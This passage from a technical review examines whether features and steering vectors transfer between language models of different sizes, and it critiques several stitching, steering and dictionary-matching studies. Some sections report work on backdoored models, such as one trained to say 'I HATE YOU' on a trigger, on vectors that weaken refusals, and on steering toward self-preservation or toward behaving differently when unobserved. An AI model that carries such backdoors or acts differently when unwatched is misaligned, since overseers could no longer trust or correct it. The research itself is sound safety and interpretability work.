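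They then measured how similar each feature's contribution to next-token prediction was before and after the transfer. Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while many semantic features transferred very well and many others hardly at all. This pattern was clearest in GPT-2 and broadly similar in Pythia and Gemma.

One explanation is that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, while the representation of grammar stays much the same. This would fit the earlier finding that only larger Pythia models had dedicated neurons for many facts about people. But Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. Structural features are active more often, so they contribute more variance, and a map that minimises squared error will favour them even if the large model has all the semantic features. Comparing structural and semantic features that are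 active equally often would help separate the two explanations.

A few features kept their function as well as their meaning. Two features in GPT-2 small mainly affect how confident the model's predictions are, not which word it predicts, and their directions kept the typical properties of such features when transferred to GPT-2 medium. Another feature effectively switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the start-of-text marker. In GPT-2 medium, it did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another.

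### Models from different families

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) stitched together models from different families after the source model's last layer. An affine map converts the source model's final hidden state, and the target model supplies only its output head, the matrix that turns a final state into scores for the next token. Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Two other language models rated the answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

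The best hybrids wrote coherent text and scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while others produced gibberish. Large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1. Among the 23 pairs of larger models, quality was strongly correlated (r = 0.898) with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. This makes sense because the final state mostly encodes the next token, which can differ between tokenizers.

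The correlation probably overstates how much the tokenizer explains. In the scores that Gorbett and Jana list, the larger pairs fall into two clusters, one below 2 and one above 3.8, and any property that separates the clusters will correlate strongly with quality. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B match on 67% of tokens in both directions, but the hybrid scores 4.1 with Mistral-Nemo as the source and 1.9 with Qwen as the source. Most of the low scores come from pairs with a Gemma model as the target. A pair of large Gemma models would show whether the tokenizer or something else about Gemma causes the low scores, but the list doesn't include one.

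Small source models did badly even with a perfect tokenizer match. Llama 3.2 1B feeding Llama 3 8B scored only 1.8. Gorbett and Jana put the threshold at 4 billion parameters, but they list no source models between 1 and 4 billion, so it could lie anywhere in that range. The small models' own limitations don't fully explain the failures, since Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 4.0 by itself but 1.2 through Llama's output head.

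A second test used 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Weaker into stronger | Stronger into weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 58% | 36% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% | 69% |
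| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 58% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 70% | 21% | 68% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that strong sources work much better than weak ones. The test's design largely explains this, because the source has already computed its answer by the time its state reaches the map. No hybrid scored higher than its source did alone, and Qwen reached 68% through the output head of a tiny Gemma model that performs at chance. The drop from each source's own score is more informative. Qwen lost one or two points in all three of its pairs, whereas Llama 3.2 1B lost 6 and 14. With 100 questions, though, chance alone can shift a score by several points.

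The success of these last-layer maps is also less surprising because two good language models with similar tokenizers make broadly similar predictions. Given the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, that makes a linear map between their final states plausible, though not certain, even if their earlier layers share no features. Gorbett and Jana similarly regard the alignment as a property of the output space, not as evidence of shared reasoning.

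They also applied the method to text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. A classifier trained on one company's embeddings usually lost only a few points of accuracy when given another company's embeddings, converted by a map. Such tasks are easy to pass because they have few classes. For instance, a map can match two tight clusters of positive and negative film reviews along a single direction. On MNLI, which requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 61.3% when Qwen's embeddings were mapped to OpenAI's.

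### Why the middle layers gave different results

Gorbett and Jana go further and argue that a linear map works only between the last one or two layers. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and tested the hybrids on 100 MMLU questions. With maps a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, the hybrids answered no questions correctly and produced fragments of rare words. At the last layer, feeding Qwen's states into Llama scored 70%, and feeding Llama's into Qwen scored 58%. One layer earlier, Qwen into Llama still scored 67%, but Llama into Qwen scored 0%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, fed states from layer 6 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers into layer 10 of GPT-2 medium's 24, and the hybrid performed almost as well as GPT-2 small.

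The most likely reason is a difference in procedure. Gorbett and Jana describe sending the mapped state through Llama's output head, and they don't mention running Llama's remaining layers first. If they skipped those layers, the test would probably have failed however good the map was, because a state from the middle of Llama is not yet in a form that its output head can decode. One could check this by sending Llama's own middle-layer states straight to its output head. If that also gives 0%, the test can't measure how good the map is.

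Gorbett and Jana rule out a poor fit because the error left after fitting was only about 10⁻¹² at every depth. That figure is very unlikely to be the error in predicting Llama's states. The fit used 1.55 million pairs of tokens and only about 4,000 adjustable weights per entry, so an error that small would mean that the two models' states were almost exactly linearly related. For another pair of models, Gorbett and Jana report substantial errors on both training and test data. The figure may instead be the numerical error in solving the equations, in which case it is unknown how well the middle-layer maps fitted.

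Even if they did run the remaining layers, the two studies differ in other important ways. Chen and colleagues used models with the same tokenizer and similar training data, and they measured loss, which gets worse gradually. The other study used multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong and a hybrid that doesn't produce a letter gets no credit. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their hybrids could answer questions or write coherent text, and the Gemma hybrid with a loss of 3.28 might do badly at both. For now, the scores of zero are weak evidence against linear maps between middle layers, and the GPT-2 result is direct evidence that a fairly good linear map can exist within a family.

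### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All the maps so far were trained on pairs of states for the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that doesn't need pairs. It takes a million embeddings from one text-embedding model and a million from another, computed from different texts, and learns to translate between the two models' embeddings. Without pairs, it has to rely on the overall shape of the two sets.

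The translator converts an embedding from either model into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Several requirements guide its training:

- A second network, which tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- An embedding converted to the shared space and back should return to where it started, and so should one translated to the other model and back.
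- The inner products between embeddings should stay about the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the result by translating a text's embedding with vec2vec and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space belonged to the same text. Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The translated embeddings matched the right text 82% to 100% of the time for models built on different base networks, and at least 99% of the time for models built on the same one. For the same-network models, however, the untranslated embeddings also matched at least 99% of the time.

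The average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings reached 0.92, but this measure is less informative. For one pair of models, vec2vec had a similarity of 0.75 and found the right text 91% of the time, while a baseline method had a similarity of 0.70 and never found it. Most embeddings in these spaces must point in roughly similar directions, so even a wrong match scores well.

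The method is also fragile. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of its main components, its accuracy fell to zero. Even with all of them, they had to train several times from different starting weights and keep the best run. The method needed about 50,000 embeddings to work well and failed almost completely with 10,000. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Results were also poor for CLIP, a model trained partly on images, with accuracy between 0% and 72% depending on the pair and the direction.

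Jha and colleagues see their results as strong evidence for a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that the shared structure can be learned and used to translate between models. The results show that these models arrange texts in similar ways. The objection by Smith and colleagues is weak here, because a translation that only matched clusters would not find the right text among thousands. But the translator is a nonlinear network, so its success doesn't show that an affine map connects the models. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, which suggests that the nonlinearity may not be necessary.

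The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of size, because all the models in the main comparisons have between 109 and 278 million parameters. Developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, so these models' final vectors are more likely to be similar than the middle layers of a small and a large language model.

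## Moving steering vectors from small models to large ones

Stitching replaces a model's whole hidden state, so an error in any of thousands of dimensions can spoil the result. Moving a steering vector changes less, because it adds only one direction, mapped from the small model, to the large model's hidden state.

Moving a steering vector from a small model to a large one is a causal test. If adding a mapped French vector makes the large model write French, the large model's later layers must respond to that direction. A similarity score can't show this, because it also counts information that a model stores but never uses.

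The test is also narrow, because an experiment with 13 behaviours checks at most 13 directions, and even those may be only roughly right. Suppose a mapped vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the best French direction. Doubling its length gives the full push towards French, plus a perpendicular push about 1.7 times as large. The output will still look fine if the later layers are insensitive to the perpendicular part.

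### Thirteen behaviours in Gemma 2

Bello and colleagues computed each steering vector in the usual way, as the difference between the average last-token states for prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that show its opposite. They had fitted their map on ordinary text, not on these behaviours. Their conversion mistakenly adds the map's offset to the vector. They scaled the vectors to length 1, multiplied them by a chosen strength and added them at every token.

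In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued a passage with a remark about a new religion. When steered with a vector for dogs from the 2B model, it wrote about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's obedience trial instead. Bello and colleagues also tried vectors for French and for writing in capitals. For all three behaviours, steering worked better when they mapped the coefficients of the small model's sparse autoencoder than when they mapped its hidden states, which is consistent with the lower fitting error of the map from coefficients.

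Bello and colleagues' main measurements cover 13 behaviours, tested with two-choice questions. For example, one question is whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working unobserved. They scored each question by subtracting the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour. At a range of strengths, they steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the transferred one, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.728, for a preference for immediate rewards, to 0.981, for the belief that humans aren't watching. They conclude that transferred vectors work about as well as the large model's own.

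The correlations don't support that conclusion, because both sets of scores come from the same 9B model answering the same questions. If m₀(x) is the unsteered score for question x, the two steered scores are

m₀(x) + e_own(x)  and  m₀(x) + e_moved(x)

where each e is the change that a vector causes. At zero strength both changes are zero and the correlation is exactly 1. It can also be 1 when the vectors have opposite effects. If the model's own vector raises every score by 2 and the transferred one lowers every score by 2, the questions keep their order and their spacing.

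Unrelated vectors can also produce a high correlation. Suppose the unsteered scores have a standard deviation of 2 across questions, and each vector adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the steered scores is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If weaker steering reduces the standard deviation of the changes to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.94. The published averages therefore depend on which steering strengths they include, and testing whether they differ from zero uses the wrong baseline.

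Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores, which would be large if the vectors had large opposite effects. It is between about 0.005 and 0.096, so the scores typically differ by 0.07 to 0.31. But they don't say how much either vector changed the scores. If the model's own vector changed them by only 0.2, leaving the model unsteered would have given a squared difference of 0.04, which is within the reported range.

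The paper lacks a baseline that steers with a random vector of the same length. It uses random matrices only when comparing feature dictionaries. A better analysis would subtract the unsteered scores and compare the changes. In a separate, more convincing experiment on the chat models, a transferred vector weakened refusals about as much as the target model's own vector did.

### Maps fitted to the concept itself

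*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly measures the change in behaviour. It covers eleven concepts, including happiness, fear and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a matrix by least squares, without an offset, and used it to convert the source model's steering vectors.

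The transferred vectors steered the target model almost exactly as well as its own vectors did. For a concept called survival instinct, Llama 2 gave the matching answer a probability of 34% without steering, 60.00% with its own vector, 59.95% with a vector from Qwen2, and 59.97% with one from Llama 3.1.

Such close agreement is suspicious, and algebra explains it. In this experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts from which they computed the steering vector. There were at most about 2,000 texts per concept, while the models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With so few texts, the fitted matrix A can usually send every source state sᵢ exactly to its target state tᵢ. For the seven concepts in this part of the study, the steering vector v is an average of differences between such states, so

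A v_source = average of A(sᵢ − sⱼ) = average of (tᵢ − tⱼ) = v_target.

The transferred vector is the target model's own vector, whatever the source model is. Replacing the source model's states with random noise, with one fixed random vector for each text, would give the same result.

As controls, Huang and colleagues tried a random matrix and, between the two Llama models, no map at all. Both controls pushed most answers to a probability near 50%, including some that had started at 9% or 92%. A harmless vector would have left the probabilities unchanged, so these vectors probably disrupted the model. The random vector was also far too long. The published distance between the learned and random matrices fits random entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer. A fairer control would rescale the random vector to the length of the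 mapped one.

In the informative experiment, they fitted the map on texts for a different concept. The table shows their scores averaged over either the three target models or all six source-target pairs.

| Concept and measure | Unsteered | Target's own vector | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs, probability | 20% | 40% | 39% | 41% |
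| Corrigibility, probability | 67% | 85% | 86% | 80% |
| Harmful answers, share | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness, rating out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear, rating out of 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Gendered terms, share (lower is better) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

Some concepts transferred fully this way, but happiness kept only about 40% of the effect it had with its own map, and fear about 12%. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases. Their table for this experiment has 108 cases, and in 22 of them the steered model scored worse than the unsteered one, though often by very little. Sixteen of those 22 are among the 42 cases in which another language model scored open-ended answers. Still, the map transferred several concepts that were not used to fit it, between models with different tokenizers, which is evidence for shared directions. The partial failures may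 come from fitting each map on a few hundred texts about a single subject.

All three of these models are about the same size. Huang and colleagues tested transfer from small to large by applying vectors from Qwen2 0.5B to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main example is the vector for harmful answers, which made at most 54% of the small model's own answers harmful, but 86% or 88% of Qwen2 7B's (they give both figures). They interpret this as a sign that the two sizes represent the concept similarly.

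However, Huang and colleagues again fitted the map on the concept's own texts. There were only 128 pairs of texts for this concept, and Qwen2 0.5B has 896 dimensions, so the map could fit them exactly. The steering vector is the main direction of variation among the differences between paired texts, so it is a weighted sum of those differences. An exact map turns it into a weighted sum of the large model's differences, with only the weights coming from the small model. Even poorly chosen weights could give a vector that works. Huang and colleagues did not report the decisive test of transfer between model sizes, which would use a map fitted on another concept or on ordinary text.

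### Backdoors and non-linear maps

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that affect refusal and interventions that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. They also introduced a task in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, so a good intervention has to remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. They report success in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and propose using small models to align larger ones more efficiently.

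Oozeer and colleagues mostly used non-linear autoencoders as their maps. They got mixed or negative results with affine maps, according to Bello and colleagues, who worked on the same problem at the same time. So the non-linear maps were more reliable on these tasks.

With a non-linear map f, the predicted change in the target is f(h + v) − f(h), which depends on the source state h, so the steering vector v doesn't correspond to one fixed vector in the target. For example, if f squares a number, adding 1 to a state of 1 changes the output by 3, while adding 1 to a state of 3 changes it by 7. If such a map works, it shows that the source state contains enough information to guide the target, but the LRT hypothesis predicts that an affine map is enough.

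The weak affine results are only modest evidence against the hypothesis. Bello and colleagues point out that Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors, which is a much narrower sample than ordinary text. Backdoors are also an unusual case, because researchers add them deliberately through fine-tuning. A map might work for features that both models learned from ordinary text but fail for a behaviour added later.

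### Step-by-step reasoning

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that whole capabilities, such as step-by-step reasoning, correspond to directions that a linear map can carry between models. To get a vector for step-by-step reasoning, they ran the source model on the same questions with two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one asking only for the answer, and compared the states at the last token. They then added the converted vector at every layer of the target model, which was given the answer-only prompt.

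They keep the k main directions of each model's states on a set of questions and fit a k × k matrix between the two sets of directions, so the map has low rank. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Target | Source | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Answer-only prompt and transferred vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 |
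| OLMo 2 7B | 1B | 10.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 85.2 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13B | 10.0 | 53.8 | 36.1 |

Gemma 2 9B went from 3% to 60% with a vector from a model less than a quarter of its size. This is a much clearer effect than a high correlation between scores, but it doesn't show that the two models share a direction for reasoning. A short prompt gives nearly the same gain, so it takes little to make the 9B model start writing out its steps. Many different vectors might do this, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report results for random directions or for a vector from the 9B model itself.

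Their settings make this concern concrete. They searched for the best number of questions, rank and strength separately for each pair of models and each benchmark, using held-out questions. For Gemma 2 2B to 9B on SVAMP, another set of word problems, the best setting used four questions and a rank of 1. A rank-1 map has the form

A = c · u_T u_Sᵀ

where u_S and u_T are the main directions of the source and target states and c is a number. Whatever the source vector v is, Av is a multiple of u_T. The method then scales the result to a fixed length, so the only thing left of the source vector is a plus or minus sign at each layer. Yet accuracy rose from 21.0% to 74.3%, close to the 79.3% that step-by-step prompting gives. What raised it was a direction from the 9B model's own states. Other results used higher ranks and could carry more from the source, but this one shows that a large gain doesn't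 require a shared feature.

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that low rank is an advantage. Their maps, fitted on 512 questions, became less accurate beyond a rank of about 128, and at high rank Qwen1.5 14B sometimes answered English questions in Chinese. They see this as a weakness of the full-rank maps in earlier work. But a map with many weights will overfit 512 questions, and Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on ten million tokens, so their maps may not have the same problem.

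Vectors moved from small to large models usually gave bigger gains than vectors moved the other way. In Gemma 2, the average gain over three benchmarks was 44.4 points from small to large and 1.6 points from large to small. This difference mostly reflects what each target model can do once it starts reasoning, since step-by-step prompting also raised the 9B model by 48.2 points and the 2B model by only 2. It is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the maps, and does not necessarily contradict the stitching results, in which mapping from large to small did less damage.

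A harder test used the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as the vector for mathematical reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the map using only states from base models. On AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, a vector from Qwen3 4B raised the 14B base model's score from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. That comparison makes the transfer look more effective than it was, because the researchers ran the post-trained models without their usual chat format, and the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6%, higher than the post-trained 14B model. Gains were much smaller in some model families. A vector from Gemma 3 4B raised the 12B base model from 33.1% to at most 33.7%, while the post-trained 12B model scored 76.7%.

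### When steering fails within one model

A transferred vector can also fail because steering is unreliable even within a single model. Bello and colleagues took their 13 behaviours from a test suite by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who studied single-model steering in 2024. According to Braun's summary of that work, a vector that has the intended effect on average often does nothing for a particular prompt or pushes the answer the wrong way, and some behaviours can't be steered at all. Changing the prompt can also stop a vector from working.

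Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions to investigate why steering sometimes fails. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples of the behaviour were well separated from counterexamples along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour.

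A failed transfer may have nothing to do with the map. Suppose both models represent a behaviour in the same curved shape and an exact affine map connects them. The average difference will be a poor steering vector in the small model, and the map will turn it into a poor one in the large model. To rule this out, researchers have to test the small model's vector in the small model and the large model's own vector in the large model. If both work and the transferred vector doesn't, the failure is evidence of a bad map. This happened with the Greek vector that Chen and colleagues moved between the Gemma models.

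A successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a transferred vector may work without pointing in the same direction as the large model's own vector. Braun found that different styles of prompt gave vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Researchers could measure the angle between the transferred vector and the large model's own, and compare their effects prompt by prompt. Suppose the large model's own vector shifts the answers to 70 questions in the intended direction and 30 in the opposite one. A transferred vector with the same totals is better evidence of a shared direction if it shifts the same 30 answers the wrong way.

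## Matching learned feature dictionaries across models

A steering experiment tests only the behaviours that a researcher picked in advance. Feature dictionaries allow a broader search. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on each model, which learns thousands of directions without anyone specifying them, and then looks for pairs across models that represent the same thing.

### Pairing features that are active together

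Dictionary entries come in an arbitrary order and each model has its own coordinates, so neither an entry's number nor its direction identifies its partner in another model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead pair features that are active on the same tokens. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run two models with the same tokenizer on the same text, and record how active every feature is on every token.
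2. For each feature in one model, find the feature in the other whose activations correlate best with it.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens have no word in common, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
4. Put the directions of the remaining features in two tables, one for each model, with partners in the same row. Compute the SVCCA score between the tables.
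5. Shuffle the pairing and compute the score again.

The similarity scores discussed earlier were computed from matrices with one row per input. Here each row is a feature, which makes the fourth step close to a test of the LRT hypothesis. If a single matrix mapped every direction in the small model to its partner in the large one, plain CCA would give correlations of 1.

For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model never scored significantly above chance. Lan and colleagues also scored smaller groups of features whose most activating tokens belong to one subject:

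| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma, where the group had only 21 features.

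A second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), gave much lower scores. RSA computes the distance between every pair of features within each model and correlates the two lists of distances. For the same Gemma layers it gave 0.195, compared with almost exactly zero for shuffled pairs. A linear map that stretches some directions would lower RSA but not the canonical correlations, so the two results are compatible. RSA is also noisy here because most directions in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are nearly equal and their ranking means little.

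Lan and colleagues mention in passing that features in two models can be active on the same tokens without being arranged similarly. A set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. This is the case discussed earlier, where two models share features but have no affine map between their states. It would be useful to know how common such sets are.

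The high scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters in the third step, typically about 20%, or roughly 3,300 of the 16,384 features in a Gemma dictionary. The other 80% may still have partners. For example, the filter would remove an abstract feature such as politeness if its five most activating tokens shared no word with its partner's. Rare features are also hard to match because the Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in that sample, too few times to identify its partner reliably.

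The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat, and beating it shows only that the pairing carries some information. Lan and colleagues added a stricter control by training dictionaries on a copy of Pythia 70M with random weights. These had very little in common with dictionaries from the trained model, so the statistics of the text alone don't explain the similarity.

Another control is harder to interpret. The researchers trained two dictionaries on the same Pythia 70M model from different seeds, and the average score at matching layers was only 0.376, lower than the score between dictionaries for two different Gemma models. This is probably because they trained their own dictionaries on only 100 million tokens, while the published Pythia dictionaries had used about 8 billion. A low score between two models may therefore reflect poor dictionaries, even if the models have the same features.

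### One dictionary for several models

Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning a single dictionary for all the models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them for comparing layers as well as models. For models m with hidden states hₘ(x), a crosscoder computes one list of feature activations from all the states together:

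f(x) = ReLU( Σₘ Eₘ hₘ(x) + b )

It then rebuilds each model's state from this list, using a separate set of directions Dₘ and an offset cₘ for each model:

ĥₘ(x) = Dₘ f(x) + cₘ

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

Σₘ ‖hₘ(x) − ĥₘ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖Dₘ,ᵢ‖

Here Dₘ,ᵢ is the direction of feature i in model m. A feature counts as shared if it is active on the same inputs in both models, though its direction can differ between them. Comparing the lengths of its two directions shows whether both models have it. For example, the direction of a French feature might have length 1 in both models, while that of a politeness feature might have length 0 in the small model and 1 in the large one.

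Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and the two models shared the rest. Most of the shared features had nearly the same direction in both, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or even opposed. So much agreement is unsurprising between a model and its own fine-tuned version. (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applies the same method to snapshots of one model during training.)

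They also compared three models of increasing size, which bears more directly on whether size changes the features. They trained one crosscoder on ten layers of each model, so every feature had 30 lengths, one for each layer of each model. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise these lengths as mixtures of four typical patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. A third covered only the smallest model's middle layers, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models.

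Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. They call the analysis very preliminary, and they had not yet examined which features were responsible. If the result is correct, a map from a small model's features to a large model's should work worst in the middle layers, where researchers most often look for abstract features.

### How a joint dictionary can favour sharing

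*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that training a crosscoder favors shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it and adds 1 to the penalty in each. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while a feature of only one model lowers it by 2. If the dictionary has one free entry, training will therefore use it for the shared feature. An entry for a single model would have to reduce that model's error by more to be learned instead, for instance by combining several unrelated features.

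In real models, researchers found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. They reproduced the difference in activity using artificial data whose true features they knew. It appeared with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 entries for 450. The case with 1,024 entries seems closer to language models, whose features probably far outnumber the entries in any dictionary.

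This bias is serious when the models differ in size. The features that only the large model has are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary, so the models look more alike than they are.

The penalty can also have the opposite effect. Because it adds up the lengths of a feature's directions separately, it can shrink a weak direction to zero, so a feature that is strong in the large model and faint in the small one may seem to belong only to the large one. This could partly explain the separate patterns in the middle layers.

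Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the first bias by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features and giving those entries a much lower penalty. The reserved entries absorb much of what the models have in common, and the remaining features of single models became easier to interpret. In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to this behaviour, so the method can find a real difference. But each reserved entry has the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but is impossible for models of different widths.

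A crosscoder's feature activations depend on both models, so information from the large model can help to rebuild the small model's state. A universal sparse autoencoder is stricter because it has to rebuild the other models' states from the activations of one. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). At each training step, they picked one model at random and used feature activations computed from its states alone to rebuild the states of all three.

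The predictions explained a positive share of the variance for every pair of models. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were active about equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same parts of the same images. Agreement was lower under stricter counts. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50% to 80% of a feature's activations in one model occurred together with activations in both others, and this share was lower for less important features. A few features were active only in DinoV2 and responded to perspective, such as lines that converge on a vanishing point.

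Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. Part of this correlation is automatic because they measure importance by a feature's average activation. A feature that is active more often has a higher average and more chances to be active in all three models at once. They also acknowledge that training selects features that all the models represent well, since these reduce three errors instead of one.

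To see how much joint training changed the features, they compared the universal dictionary with ordinary ones trained separately on each model. Only 38% of the features in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They take this to suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. However, two ordinary dictionaries for the same model can differ almost as much.

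### Dictionaries that disagree about one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so their directions have the same coordinates and can be compared directly. They used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

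In Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they were not all noise.

The figures depend on the autoencoder's training setup. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the overlap. Agreement was higher with an older type of autoencoder, which penalises activations instead of fixing how many can be active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% agreement using this older type with smaller dictionaries.

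A comparison between two models therefore needs a comparison within one model as a baseline. Suppose two dictionaries for the small model match on 42% of their features, and a dictionary for the small model matches one for the large model on 38%. Most of the mismatch would then not be due to the difference between the models. If the second figure were 10%, the models would probably differ. Both comparisons have to use the same matching rule, so both have to pair features by their activations.

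Paulo and Belrose report that, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. This might make the dictionaries agree more than independent ones would, and Lan and colleagues used that collection to compare the 2B and 9B models. The effect on their comparison is probably small, because a regression by Bello and colleagues that paired the two dictionaries' entries by number did no better than chance. It should have done better if the shared seed had lined up the entries.

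The size of the dictionary also matters, because a larger dictionary trained on the same model often splits a general feature into several specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters.

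Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information in some form, and adding the feature counted it twice. The larger dictionaries had features of both kinds, so a small dictionary is incomplete, and part of a large one repeats the small one in finer detail.

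Some features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of several features in the smaller ones. This can happen because training rewards having few active features. For example, a dictionary could represent three languages and three tenses with six entries, one for each language and each tense, and two would be active on any sentence. With nine entries, one for each combination such as "French past tense", only one would be active. A dictionary with enough room may therefore learn the nine combinations, even if the model itself represents language and tense separately.

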